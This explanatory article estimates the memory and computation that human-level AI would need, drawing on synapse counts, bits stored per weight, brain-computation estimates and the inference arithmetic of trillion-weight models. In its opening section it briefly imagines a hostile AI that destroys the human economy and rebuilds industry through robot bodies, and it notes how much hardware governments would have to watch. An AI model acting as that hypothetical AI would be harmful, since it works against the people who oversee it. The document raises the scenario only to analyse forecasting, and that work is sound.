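# Hardware requirements of human-scale AI, and whether a trillion-weight AGI can run on wafer-scale chips

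## What it means for an AI system to be human-scale and to run on a machine

The hardware requirement of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the memory, arithmetic and data traffic that a computer must supply to run it. Many researchers call a system that could do what people do artificial general intelligence (AGI), and estimates of the hardware it would need range from a single gaming computer to a hall full of specialised chips. Some estimates are based on the number of connections or signals in the human brain, and others on the AI systems that companies already operate. The largest open systems of 2026 have between one and three trillion weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. They run on racks of linked chips or on wafer-scale chips, which are processors that each take up a whole silicon wafer.

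The requirement matters for forecasting because it affects how many machines could host such a system, what each copy would cost to run, and how fast the system could change itself. Byrnes (2023) describes some of the consequences in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Governments would have only a few sites to watch if human-level AI needs thousands of high-end chips, but far too many if one gaming PC is enough. A hostile AI that had destroyed the human economy could hardly rebuild industry from scrap if it needed 10,000 high-end chips to control each robot body. A low estimate would also refute some sceptics' argument that human-level AI will never come because it would take an impossible amount of computing and electricity. Finally, the more suitable chips exist when somebody finds the right algorithm, the more copies can start at once, an effect researchers discuss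 as compute overhang.

Byrnes also answers two objections to asking the question. He argues that absolute size matters even if bigger systems always beat smaller ones, because some dangers depend on an absolute level of ability. An AI that can design a pandemic can do so whether or not a more capable one exists. That seems right for pandemics but less so for economic questions, where people choose between systems by comparing them. Byrnes also thought a startup or a university group might reach human level first on modest hardware, which was his answer to the objection that the earliest human-level systems will barely run on the world's biggest clusters, whatever later ones need. So far the strongest models have come from companies with enormous clusters, but those companies need the clusters mainly to train models and serve many users, and running a single copy takes far less hardware.

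### Three senses of "human-scale"

People who compare AI systems with humans often mix up three properties. A system is brain-sized if it has about as many adjustable connections as a human brain, a number commonly put at roughly 100 trillion. It is human-capable if it can do the work that people do, and human-speed if it thinks or writes at least as fast as a person. Existing systems show that a system can have one of these properties and lack another.

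*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and the 100 trillion synapses connecting them, matching the human brain in number of parts, on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. The software uses brain scans to set how densely each region connects to the others, but it draws the strength of each connection at random and never changes it, so the simulated brain learns nothing. Its firing patterns resemble those of a resting brain, with or without epilepsy, but it performs no human task. To save memory, the software can regenerate a connection from a random seed whenever a neuron fires instead of storing it, which would be impossible if the connections held anything learned.

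*Persia* (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested a system for training commercial recommender models, which predict what a user will click on. The test model was brain-sized, with 100 trillion weights, but it only predicted clicks on advertisements. All but 12 million of those weights sat in a lookup table with entries for things such as users and items, and the team padded the data with random identifiers to make the table large enough.

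Systems with human-like ability are easier to find than systems as large as the brain. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, about one for every 36 connections in the brain. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model took about two hours to finish a problem in computational astrophysics that would typically take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. In that time it cross-checked more than 20 papers, found inconsistencies in published formulas and wrote over 3,000 lines of code. The company chose this example itself, and it acknowledges that K3 trails the best closed models and may make unexpected decisions when a user's intent is unclear. K3 can do a good deal of skilled work, though not everything that people can do. Whether that makes it "human-level" depends on how one defines the term. Byrnes reserves it for a system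 that could invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a standard that nearly all humans would fail to meet.

A system can be fast without either of the other two. The startup Taalas has built a chip, the HC1, with a small language model wired into the silicon. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion weights and is far less capable than K3. It writes over 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, which heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports is almost ten times faster than earlier products. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a person speaking 150 words a minute produces a little over three tokens a second, and the chip is about five thousand times faster.

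Speed and ability should therefore be specified separately in any forecast. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a 2023 gaming PC can run human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a 2033 gaming PC can run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

### What the machine stores and what it does

A language model consists of layers, each a block of weights. The computer turns a token into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by the first layer's weights, and passes the result through the remaining layers in order. It uses the last layer's output to predict the next token. It repeats these steps for every token it writes, because each new token depends on those before it. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the example of Llama 2 70B, an older model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers.

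That model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for each token. Most very large models are sparse. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, divides many of its layers into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Its total weights therefore far exceed its active weights, the ones used for any one token. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion total weights and 32 billion active weights. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, and NVIDIA (2026) lists its active weights as 104 billion.

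Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight, commonly 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits saves memory but rounds the weights more coarsely. Taalas stores its small model in a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights and acknowledges some loss of quality compared with the same model on ordinary chips. Moonshot AI used 4-bit weights in the later stages of K3's training, which lets a model adapt to the rounding.

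During training, the computer processes a huge body of text and adjusts the model's weights after each portion. When the model runs, the weights stay fixed, and the computer has to write only the KV cache, a working memory for each open request. The cache stores intermediate results for every token so far, so the computer doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. It grows with the length of the text. For a trillion-weight model with a prompt of 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates a cache of 280 megabytes per user.

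The operator of a model usually groups many requests into a batch. The chips process the batch together, reading each weight once for all of the requests. The requests share the weights, but each has its own KV cache.

### Three formulas

Most of the arithmetic of running a model comes down to three lines:

memory in bytes = weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

operations per token ≈ 2 × active weights

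time per token, for one request ≥ bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth

The 2 in the middle line counts one multiplication and one addition per active weight. Each is one FLOP, an arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The line leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares the new token with the earlier ones, an omission that matters more as texts get longer. Memory bandwidth, in the last line, is the number of bytes per second that the chips can read from their memory. The last line gives a minimum because a chip can't calculate with a weight until it has read it from memory.

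The table gives the formulas' results for a model with a trillion weights on the machine in Epoch AI's example, an Nvidia rack of 72 linked chips with 13.4 terabytes (TB) of memory and 576 TB per second of bandwidth.

| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Time to read all of them once |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 3.5 milliseconds |
| 8 | 1 TB | 1.7 milliseconds |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | 0.87 milliseconds |

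The number of operations does not depend on precision. A dense trillion-weight model takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. A model with 32 billion active weights, such as Kimi K2, takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁰, or about 31 times fewer. Sparsity does not reduce the memory needed, because any expert may be used next.

Sparsity's effect on reading time depends on batch size. For a single request, the chips read only the active weights, which take up 16 gigabytes (GB) at 4 bits, and could in principle finish in a few hundredths of a millisecond on the same rack. In a large batch, different requests use different experts, so the chips read nearly all the weights. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each step of the batch reads the full 500 GB.

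Real machines take much longer per step than the theoretical minimum. Epoch AI fitted its performance model of the rack to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model, and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised bandwidth, plus a delay of 5 milliseconds at every step. These corrections raise the minimum of 0.87 milliseconds to about 8, which gives each user about 125 tokens a second. The formulas are useful for determining what is possible, but predicting actual speed requires corrections of this size.

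Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, reading that text once takes about 10²⁴ operations, and adjusting the weights triples the total, by the usual rule of thumb. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 6.4 × 10¹³ operations, so training takes as much computation as more than 40 billion such answers. The gap seems to be much smaller for people. Byrnes points out that raising a child into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the brain activity of one year of that engineer's work, whereas Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for this difference, and it makes the brain a less reliable guide to the computation needed for training than to the computation needed for running.

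### Four tests for "can it run?"

Asking whether a machine can run a model means asking whether the model fits, whether it runs fast enough, how many users it can serve, and whether it is worth the cost.

Whether a model fits on a machine depends on the machine's memory. At 4 bits each, a trillion weights take up less than a twentieth of the rack's 13.4 TB. Each of its 72 chips holds about 186 GB, so three would be enough for the weights alone. The 100-trillion-weight recommender needs 200 TB at 16 bits, and Lian and colleagues spread it over 30 cloud machines with 12 TB each. By the first formula, K3 needs 1.4 TB and would just fit on eight of the rack's chips, but Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more because the model runs more efficiently across a large group of chips with fast links between them.

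Speed depends on memory bandwidth, and a machine can have enough bandwidth but too little memory. Byrnes's gaming PC has an RTX 4090 graphics card, which reads about 1 TB per second. That would be enough to read the 16 GB of active weights about 60 times a second and produce tokens well above the pace of speech, but the card's memory holds less than a twentieth of the full 500 GB. Adding chips increases both memory and bandwidth, and each extra chip reduces the time spent reading weights. But the chips must also exchange results several times in every layer, and Erdil shows that the time spent waiting for these exchanges grows with the number of chips. Beyond a certain number, adding another chip makes every token slower, regardless of budget.

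How many users a machine can serve depends on the batch. For a dense model with short texts, Erdil takes the time per token to be the larger of two quantities: the time to read the weights, and the time to do the arithmetic for everybody in the batch. Reading takes the same time for one user as for a hundred. Arithmetic grows with each user. As long as reading takes longer, additional users are free, and the best batch is the one at which the two times are equal:

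best batch = bytes per weight × FLOP per second ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

The batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights does not depend on the size of the model. For Epoch AI's rack, which does 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second at 4 bits, it is about 310 requests. A sparse model does less arithmetic for the same reading, so its batch can be larger by the ratio of total to active weights, which for Kimi K2 would mean nearly 10,000 requests. But the chips also have to process users' prompts, which are long. Epoch AI finds that larger batches stop helping at about 870 users per rack with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, and at about 130 with prompts of 25,000 tokens. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of this type and its successor by the end of 2025, and each could hold a trillion-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that together they could write between 500 million and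 20 billion tokens a second, with the lower figure for very long prompts.

The last test is cost. A rack that answers one user at a time costs as much per hour as one that answers hundreds in a batch. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture by the head of the chip startup MatX, says that running a model without batches can cost up to a thousand times as much. Smaller batches are somewhat faster, and a few companies sell that speed. The lecture opens with "fast modes" that deliver tokens 2.5 times as quickly for six times the price. With ordinary batches, prices are low compared with human labour. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million tokens that K3 writes. A person talking without pause for eight hours would produce about 96,000 tokens, which would cost $1.44 at that rate, though users also pay for the text a model reads and the reasoning it writes before answering.

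## How many weights the brain's connections suggest

Nobody has yet built a machine with every human ability, so estimates of how many weights one would need often start from the brain. The usual argument has three premises. First, the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Second, each synapse is equivalent to one weight, because both determine how strongly one unit affects the next, and learning changes both. Third, a system as capable as a human needs as many adjustable connections as a human brain has. If all three are true, the system needs about 100 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they would take up 50 TB and fill nearly four of the Nvidia racks in Epoch AI's example.

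Cerebras, an American company that makes wafer-scale chips, drew on this argument in August 2021, when it announced what it called the first "brain-scale" AI system. It said that a single CS-2 machine could support models with up to 120 trillion weights, and compared this with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The weights would be stored in a separate memory unit of up to 2.4 petabytes (2,400 TB) and stream to the chip as needed. That is 20 bytes per weight, which leaves room for the extra numbers kept for each weight during training. Cerebras did not train a model of this size, and the size of the memory is not evidence of what such a model could do.

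### Counting synapses

Published synapse counts vary so much that Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, used a wide range of them to estimate the storage needed to describe every synapse in a brain. The blog Astral Codex Ten uses 10¹⁵ synapses in *Biological Anchors*, but Byrnes prefers 10¹⁴. He traces the higher figure to two sources. One is an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram. The other is a calculation that rounded several quantities up and gave every neuron the thousands of synapses typical of pyramidal cells, the large neurons of the cortex. Most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with a handful of synapses each. The lower figure, about 1,200 synapses per neuron, seems better supported.

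Even a correct count of the brain's connections may understate the number of weights, because the brain's wiring is sparse. In a dense layer of an AI model, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the weights fill a complete grid. Neurons in the cortex connect to only some of their neighbours, and Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and AI hardware, estimates in a comment on Byrnes's essay that they use at most a tenth of the possible local connections. A dense grid with the same wiring would need 10¹⁵ entries, most of them zero. Software can skip or compress zeros, but current chips work best on full grids.

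The brain also learns by growing new synapses and removing old ones, so both a synapse's location and its strength can hold information. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* sets an upper limit on the information held by location by counting the places where a new synapse could grow. For example, if a synapse could grow in any of 1,000 places, its location could record at most 10 bits.

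### What one weight can hold

One way to test whether a synapse is equivalent to one weight is to compare how many bits of information each holds. A weight stored in 16 bits holds far less than 16 bits of learned information, because training cannot put every bit to use. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much a weight holds in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training small language models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them, and the amount of information in each string is known exactly. After training, the researchers calculated how far the model could compress the strings it had seen. If a 1,000-bit string can be written in 300 bits with the model's help, the model must hold the other 700. They repeated this with larger and larger datasets until the total amount memorised stopped rising.

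The amount the models memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Models with 16-bit weights averaged 3.51 and models with 32-bit weights 3.83, so doubling the precision added only 9%. But the models in this comparison had between 80,000 and 6.9 million weights, so applying the result to a trillion-weight model means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000.

Other measurements are mostly lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits, taking the lower figure from work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who taught models invented facts instead of random strings. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the adapter stored at least 2.00 bits per adapter weight. The true figure could be higher because training was short and the method ignored partly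 learned strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' method using random labels and found about 0.8 bits per weight.

The 3.6-bit figure is therefore near the top of the range, so it gives low estimates of how many weights a system needs. It suits comparisons of raw capacity, such as the precision of synapses. The 2-bit figure from invented facts is probably a closer match for knowledge that a person can recall and use. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a huge public database of which any person knows only a small fraction, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

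### What one synapse can hold

Strong synapses are larger than weak ones, so researchers can estimate how precisely the brain sets a synapse's strength by comparing synapse sizes. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) used electron microscope images of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, from three rats. The study compared pairs of synapses that connected the same output fibre to the same branch of the receiving neuron. The two synapses in each pair had experienced the same signals, so any difference in their sizes indicates how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size.

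The differences were small. The team found 20 pairs and set aside three that came from one unusual triple synapse. Among the remaining 17, the typical variation within a pair was 8.3%, whereas the sizes of all the synapses spanned a factor of 60. The number of sizes that an observer could tell apart across that range is:

sizes = ln(60) ÷ ln(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26

The value 1.015 comes from requiring the observer to distinguish neighbouring sizes correctly 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂(26), or 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

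Later estimates are lower. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same rat tissue by sorting the synapses into non-overlapping size classes. They found 24 classes, give or take 5, and calculated a capacity of 4.1 to 4.59 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* compares several mammalian brains using another method and finds 1.9 to 3.4 bits, with 2.7 to 2.8 in the rat hippocampus.

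At 3.6 bits per weight, these results imply that a synapse has the capacity of between half a weight and one and a third weights. This supports counting one weight per synapse surprisingly well, provided we are comparing capacity.

It is much less clear how much of that capacity the brain uses. Counting a synapse's possible states measures what an ideal observer could read with a microscope, but a neuron has to recover the information from noisy signals. Bartol and colleagues note that it cannot do so from a single incoming signal, because a synapse's response varies too much from one signal to the next. New memories also interfere with old ones. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses a model with many two-state synapses and finds that the stored information grows only with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many synapses would hold ten times as much.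 *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) starts from the premise that no framework existed for measuring what a network's connections store. Multiplying 4.7 bits per synapse by 100 trillion synapses gives 59 TB, which is best read as an upper limit.

### Imitating a single neuron

Some researchers think one weight per synapse is far too few, because a neuron does more than add up its inputs. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial networks to predict when a detailed simulation of one large cortical neuron with about 1,300 inputs would fire. This required a network with five to eight layers and millions of weights. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulation, a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the complexity came from that receptor's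 effects in the neuron's branches.

Two years later, in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 weights. They built slowly fading memory into the design, so the network did not have to learn it. This reduced the number of weights per input from thousands to fewer than eight, so the original figure evidently depended as much on the imitating network as on the neuron.

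Multiplying even eight weights per synapse across the whole brain gives a misleading total of 800 trillion, because most of those weights describe how a neuron responds to its inputs, which varies little between neurons of the same type. A computer could store that description once and use it for billions of neurons, keeping separate numbers only for what each had learned. The result is therefore mainly evidence of how much calculation a neuron performs. Applying it to AI also assumes that the system has to reproduce the neuron's electrical behaviour to the millisecond, which no language model does.

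### What a person remembers

Another approach is to estimate how much an adult has learned instead of counting synapses. The psychologist Thomas Landauer made the best-known estimate in a 1986 paper, *How Much Do People Remember?* He used experiments on how much people take in and how quickly they forget it, and checked the results against how much information people need for tasks that depend on memory. People seemed to add only about two bits per second to their long-term memory, and his estimates for a lifetime were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model could store that in fewer than 300 million weights.

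Landauer estimated the memories that affect how people perform on tests, and it is hard to know how well these cover abilities such as recognising a voice or riding a bicycle. Byrnes tries to include everything. He starts with GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion weights, and guesses that it would compress to about 100 GB with little loss. This roughly agrees with the capacity measurements, since 175 billion weights at 3.6 bits each come to 79 GB. He also guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much as any person does about subjects such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and insects, so a person's knowledge of them would take up 1 GB. He thinks brain scans and studies of brain injuries suggest that at least a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. As a check, he notes that permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25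 years would also come to 10 GB, and that this rate already seems too high.

The factor of 100 is the weakest step. Byrnes has no measurement to support it and says he is open to arguments that it is far off. He answers the claim that people store much more in images, sounds and movements by saying that AI models already handle each of these at least decently. He believes every one of those models would compress to under a gigabyte.

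If Byrnes is right, the brain stores about a thousandth of a bit per synapse, and he needs to explain why it has so many synapses. Part of his explanation is that the visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, whereas an image-recognition model can learn this once and apply the same weights everywhere in a picture. This explanation applies to only 18% of the cortex. More generally, a synapse calculates as well as stores, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. Byrnes also thinks that several neighbouring synapses may have to act together to form one useful connection, which would account for another factor of ten. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has shown that they add up to a factor of a thousand or more.

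In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of memory savants. The American savant Kim Peek reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that the text would compress to about 3 GB, or perhaps much more, since Peek also memorised telephone books, which are hard to compress. Three gigabytes is within the old limit but already 24 times Landauer's estimate, and Peek's brain also had to hold everything else he knew. The reader added that Peek seemed to draw few connections between the things he read, so his case may be better evidence of how much a brain can hold than of how much an ordinary person has stored.

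### Whether compact storage costs extra computation

Cannell objects that the amount of information in the brain does not determine how large an efficient machine must be. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he puts the brain's capacity at perhaps 10 TB, which is a little under one bit per synapse and a hundred times Byrnes's revised limit. He accepts that the information itself may be much smaller, but argues that storing information compactly usually makes it slower to use. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its weights to work out the colour of a single point. A lookup table takes up far more space but finds the colour in a few steps. Cannell thinks the brain is more like the table, because it uses many synapses, which take few resources, to save energy and calculation. A compressed copy of its knowledge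 would fit on a smaller machine but would need more operations per thought.

Byrnes replies that the brain should then need fewer operations per thought than a compact model does, but he finds that it needs more. He credits the cortex with 10¹⁴ operations per second, assigns a tenth of them to language, and assumes a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, which gives 3 × 10¹² operations per thought. He counts 3 × 10¹¹ operations for GPT-3 to process one token and learn from it, which he treats as roughly equivalent to a thought. By this reckoning, GPT-3 uses a tenth as many operations as the brain.

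That margin is too small to settle the question. By the usual rule of six operations per weight, GPT-3 needs about 10¹² operations to process a token and learn from it, which reduces its advantage to a factor of three. Cannell uses a lower estimate for the brain and concludes that the two are about equal. The comparison also treats a token as equivalent to a thought, which it may not be.

AI companies have made the kind of trade that Cannell describes. Kimi K2 stores 31 times as many weights as it uses for any one token, because its developers found it worthwhile to use more memory to save computation. This supports his general point that the cheapest machine to run need not be the one with the smallest memory, but it doesn't support 10 TB in particular. Byrnes says human-level AI might need 10 to 100 TB if his argument about memory is confused, and he lists this among the most likely ways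 he could be badly wrong.

### Stored information and room to learn

Byrnes's other correction is to separate what a system has learned from the capacity it needs to learn. He gives the example of a language model with 100 billion weights that has trained on a single token, which has enormous capacity but almost no useful information. Conversely, a system with only enough capacity to hold its final knowledge would probably learn badly. Byrnes suggests that a learner has to keep track of a vast number of possible explanations for what it observes, nearly all of them wrong, until it has enough evidence to pick out a few. It can then discard the rest.

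This fits machine learning practice, where developers often get a better small model by compressing a large trained one, or by training the small model to imitate the large one, than by training the small model from scratch. Landauer similarly speculated in 1986 that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain's physical capacity greatly exceeds what it stores.

Spare capacity in the brain may also explain why language models can recall far more facts than any person, despite having far fewer connections. One of the people Byrnes consulted suggested that brains hold 100 to 1,000 times less information than language models, and use their extra synapses to learn from less data and to cope with neurons that misfire or die. An AI running on a chip has little need for protection against dying neurons, but it may need extra capacity to learn from less data. A reader of Byrnes's essay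 objected that he had assumed the answer by supposing that a human-level system needs only enough capacity to store its knowledge.

The objection matters most for systems that learn on the job as people do, because they would need the spare capacity for as long as they kept learning. If a company trains a model in a data centre and then freezes its weights, the model no longer needs the spare capacity by the time it reaches users, so the smaller estimates are the relevant ones. Byrnes expects real human-level AI to learn on the job, because he thinks people outperform AI mainly at working out how to do things they have never done before. He still expects the learning machinery to be active less than 1% of the time, so that the system could do most of its thinking with a small, compressed store, though this is a guess about algorithms that do not exist yet.

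### The estimates converted into weights

The table converts each estimate at 3.6 bits per weight, the figure from random strings, and at 2 bits per weight, the figure from invented facts. The rows based on synapses assume 100 trillion of them.

| Basis of the estimate | Memory | Weights at 3.6 bits | Weights at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer, what adults remember | 125 megabytes | 0.28 billion | 0.5 billion |
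| Byrnes, original limit | 10 GB | 22 billion | 40 billion |
| Byrnes, revised limit | 100 GB | 220 billion | 400 billion |
| Cannell, brain's capacity | 10 TB | 22 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Synapse sizes across mammals, 1.9 to 3.4 bits | 24 to 43 TB | 53 to 94 trillion | 95 to 170 trillion |
| Bartol and colleagues, 4.7 bits per synapse | 59 TB | 130 trillion | 235 trillion |

The highest estimate is almost half a million times the lowest. The conversion rate from bits to weights is much less uncertain, but it can matter when an estimate is near a threshold. For example, at 0.8 bits per weight, the lowest measured rate, Byrnes's 100 GB would come to a trillion weights.

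The estimates differ mostly because Landauer and Byrnes estimate what a person has learned, while the synapse measurements indicate how much the tissue could hold if the brain used every distinguishable synapse size. For a model with frozen weights, a few hundred billion to a trillion weights therefore seems reasonable based on the evidence from the brain, provided that the model needs to know about as much as one person. A model that also has to know what every specialist knows would need more. The case for 100 trillion is strongest for a system that has to learn as quickly and from as little experience as a person does, and even then it assumes that engineers will find no better way to do this than the brain's.

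### Cotra's estimates

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based her estimate on how many operations per second the brain performs rather than on its number of synapses. Her 2020 draft report *Biological Anchors*, which tried to forecast when AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, puts that rate at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. By her central estimate, the largest networks of 2020 would have hundreds of trillions of weights if developers scaled them up until they performed about that many operations for each second of human thought.

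The result is close to the synapse count, but the two are only partly independent, since estimates of the brain's computation usually start from the number of synapses. The result also depends on how networks were designed in 2020, when the largest language models used all their weights for every token. A sparse model can add weights without a matching increase in computation, so the ratio she relied on is now largely a design choice.

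Cotra also considered a much smaller model, with about 750 million weights, roughly the number of bytes in the human genome. The genome contains instructions for building a brain that can learn, rather than what an adult knows, so a model of this size would have to be a compact learning procedure. Finding it would take a very long training process that stands in for evolution. The figure is close to Landauer's estimate only by coincidence.

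Cotra gave less credence to models in between. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* quotes her as saying it is "quite unlikely" that a model would be enough if it performed 10¹¹ or 10¹² operations per second of human thought and had a similar number of weights. Engineers would need to have found designs much more efficient than those of natural selection, and she saw no strong reason to expect that. Kimi K3 is now close to the model she described. It has 2.8 trillion weights and performs about 7 × 10¹¹ operations per second when writing at the pace of human speech. It does skilled work that Cotra's main estimate would have led one to expect only from far larger models, though it has not transformed the world as the Industrial Revolution did.

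## How much computation the brain performs

Cotra's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second drew on work by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith, who investigated how much arithmetic a computer would have to perform to do what a brain does. How much the computer would have to store is a separate question.

Computation and memory can require very different amounts of hardware. A reader of Byrnes's essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, calculated that imitating 68 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections updated 1,000 times a second, would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Seventeen of Nvidia's H100 chips could do this at their advertised speed. But at one byte per connection, the weights take up 68 TB. An H100 holds 80 GB, so storing them would take 850 chips.

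In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) assumes that the computer has enough memory and fast enough data links. He warns that we therefore can't tell from his figures which actual machines could match a person.

### Counting signals

The usual estimate multiplies three quantities:

FLOP per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

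Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, and that neuron fires its own spike if its voltage passes a threshold. Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second per neuron, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second.

Some neurons can fire about 100 times a second, the rate many older estimates assume, but the brain doesn't have the energy for all of them to do so. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex fire 0.16 times a second on average, and that an average of only 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrodes often record higher rates, probably because they tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual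 cortex are nearly silent.

In the simplest model, each signal takes one FLOP, which adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The computer doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either happens or doesn't. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per signal to cover complications such as learning and the way a signal's effect rises and fades. This raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Working out when each neuron fires adds a similar amount, since he allows between 100 and a million FLOP per second for each of 10¹¹ neurons.

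Learning is one of the largest uncertainties. Carlsmith thinks it fits within the same budget, partly because synapses change more slowly than they transmit signals, and partly because ordinary signalling uses over half of the cortex's energy. He acknowledges that the energy argument is fairly weak, because a process that uses very little of a cell's energy can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

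The total could also be much higher if single neurons are complicated. In the summary of his report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith mentions that the large networks Beniaguev and colleagues used to imitate one neuron could imply about 10²¹ FLOP per second for the whole brain. Spieler and colleagues later imitated the same neuron with a far smaller network, so the earlier result is now only weak evidence for such a high figure. Modelling every neuron may also be unnecessary, since about ten variables seem to describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing overall.

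### Scaling up from the retina

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure what the computer needs, and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He treated it as a device for detecting edges and motion, and knew from his work on robot vision that one such detection takes about 100 calculations. The retina sends its results to the brain along a million nerve fibres, and people can distinguish about ten images per second:

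1,000,000 fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations = 10⁹ calculations per second

Moravec estimated that the brain weighs 75,000 times as much as the retina, and rounded this to 100,000. By that ratio, the whole brain would perform 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

Both steps are open to question. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. The scaling factor depends on what one counts, because the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but up to a million times as many synapses. Carlsmith finds that Moravec's result ranges from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ depending on these choices.

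Neural networks that predict the retina's spikes need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for one retina, far more than Moravec estimated. Scaling this up to the whole brain in the same ways gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large, and because reproducing every spike may be much harder than performing the retina's function.

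Carlsmith also makes an estimate from the visual cortex. He starts with a program that recognises objects in photographs about as accurately as people do and uses 10⁹ FLOP per image. He then has to decide what share of the visual cortex does the same work, which he compares to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. His inputs, which he calls "very made-up", give between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

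### Why energy is a poor measure of computation

Physics might seem to offer a firmer limit. According to Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, the minimum energy to erase a bit is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could perform about 10²¹ FLOPs per second.

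This limits how many bits the brain can erase, but not how much useful work it can do. In theory, a computer could find the two prime factors of a large number without erasing anything, because multiplying the factors recovers the number. It would still need a great many operations. Likewise, the brain might erase few bits while doing work that an ordinary chip would need many FLOP to match.

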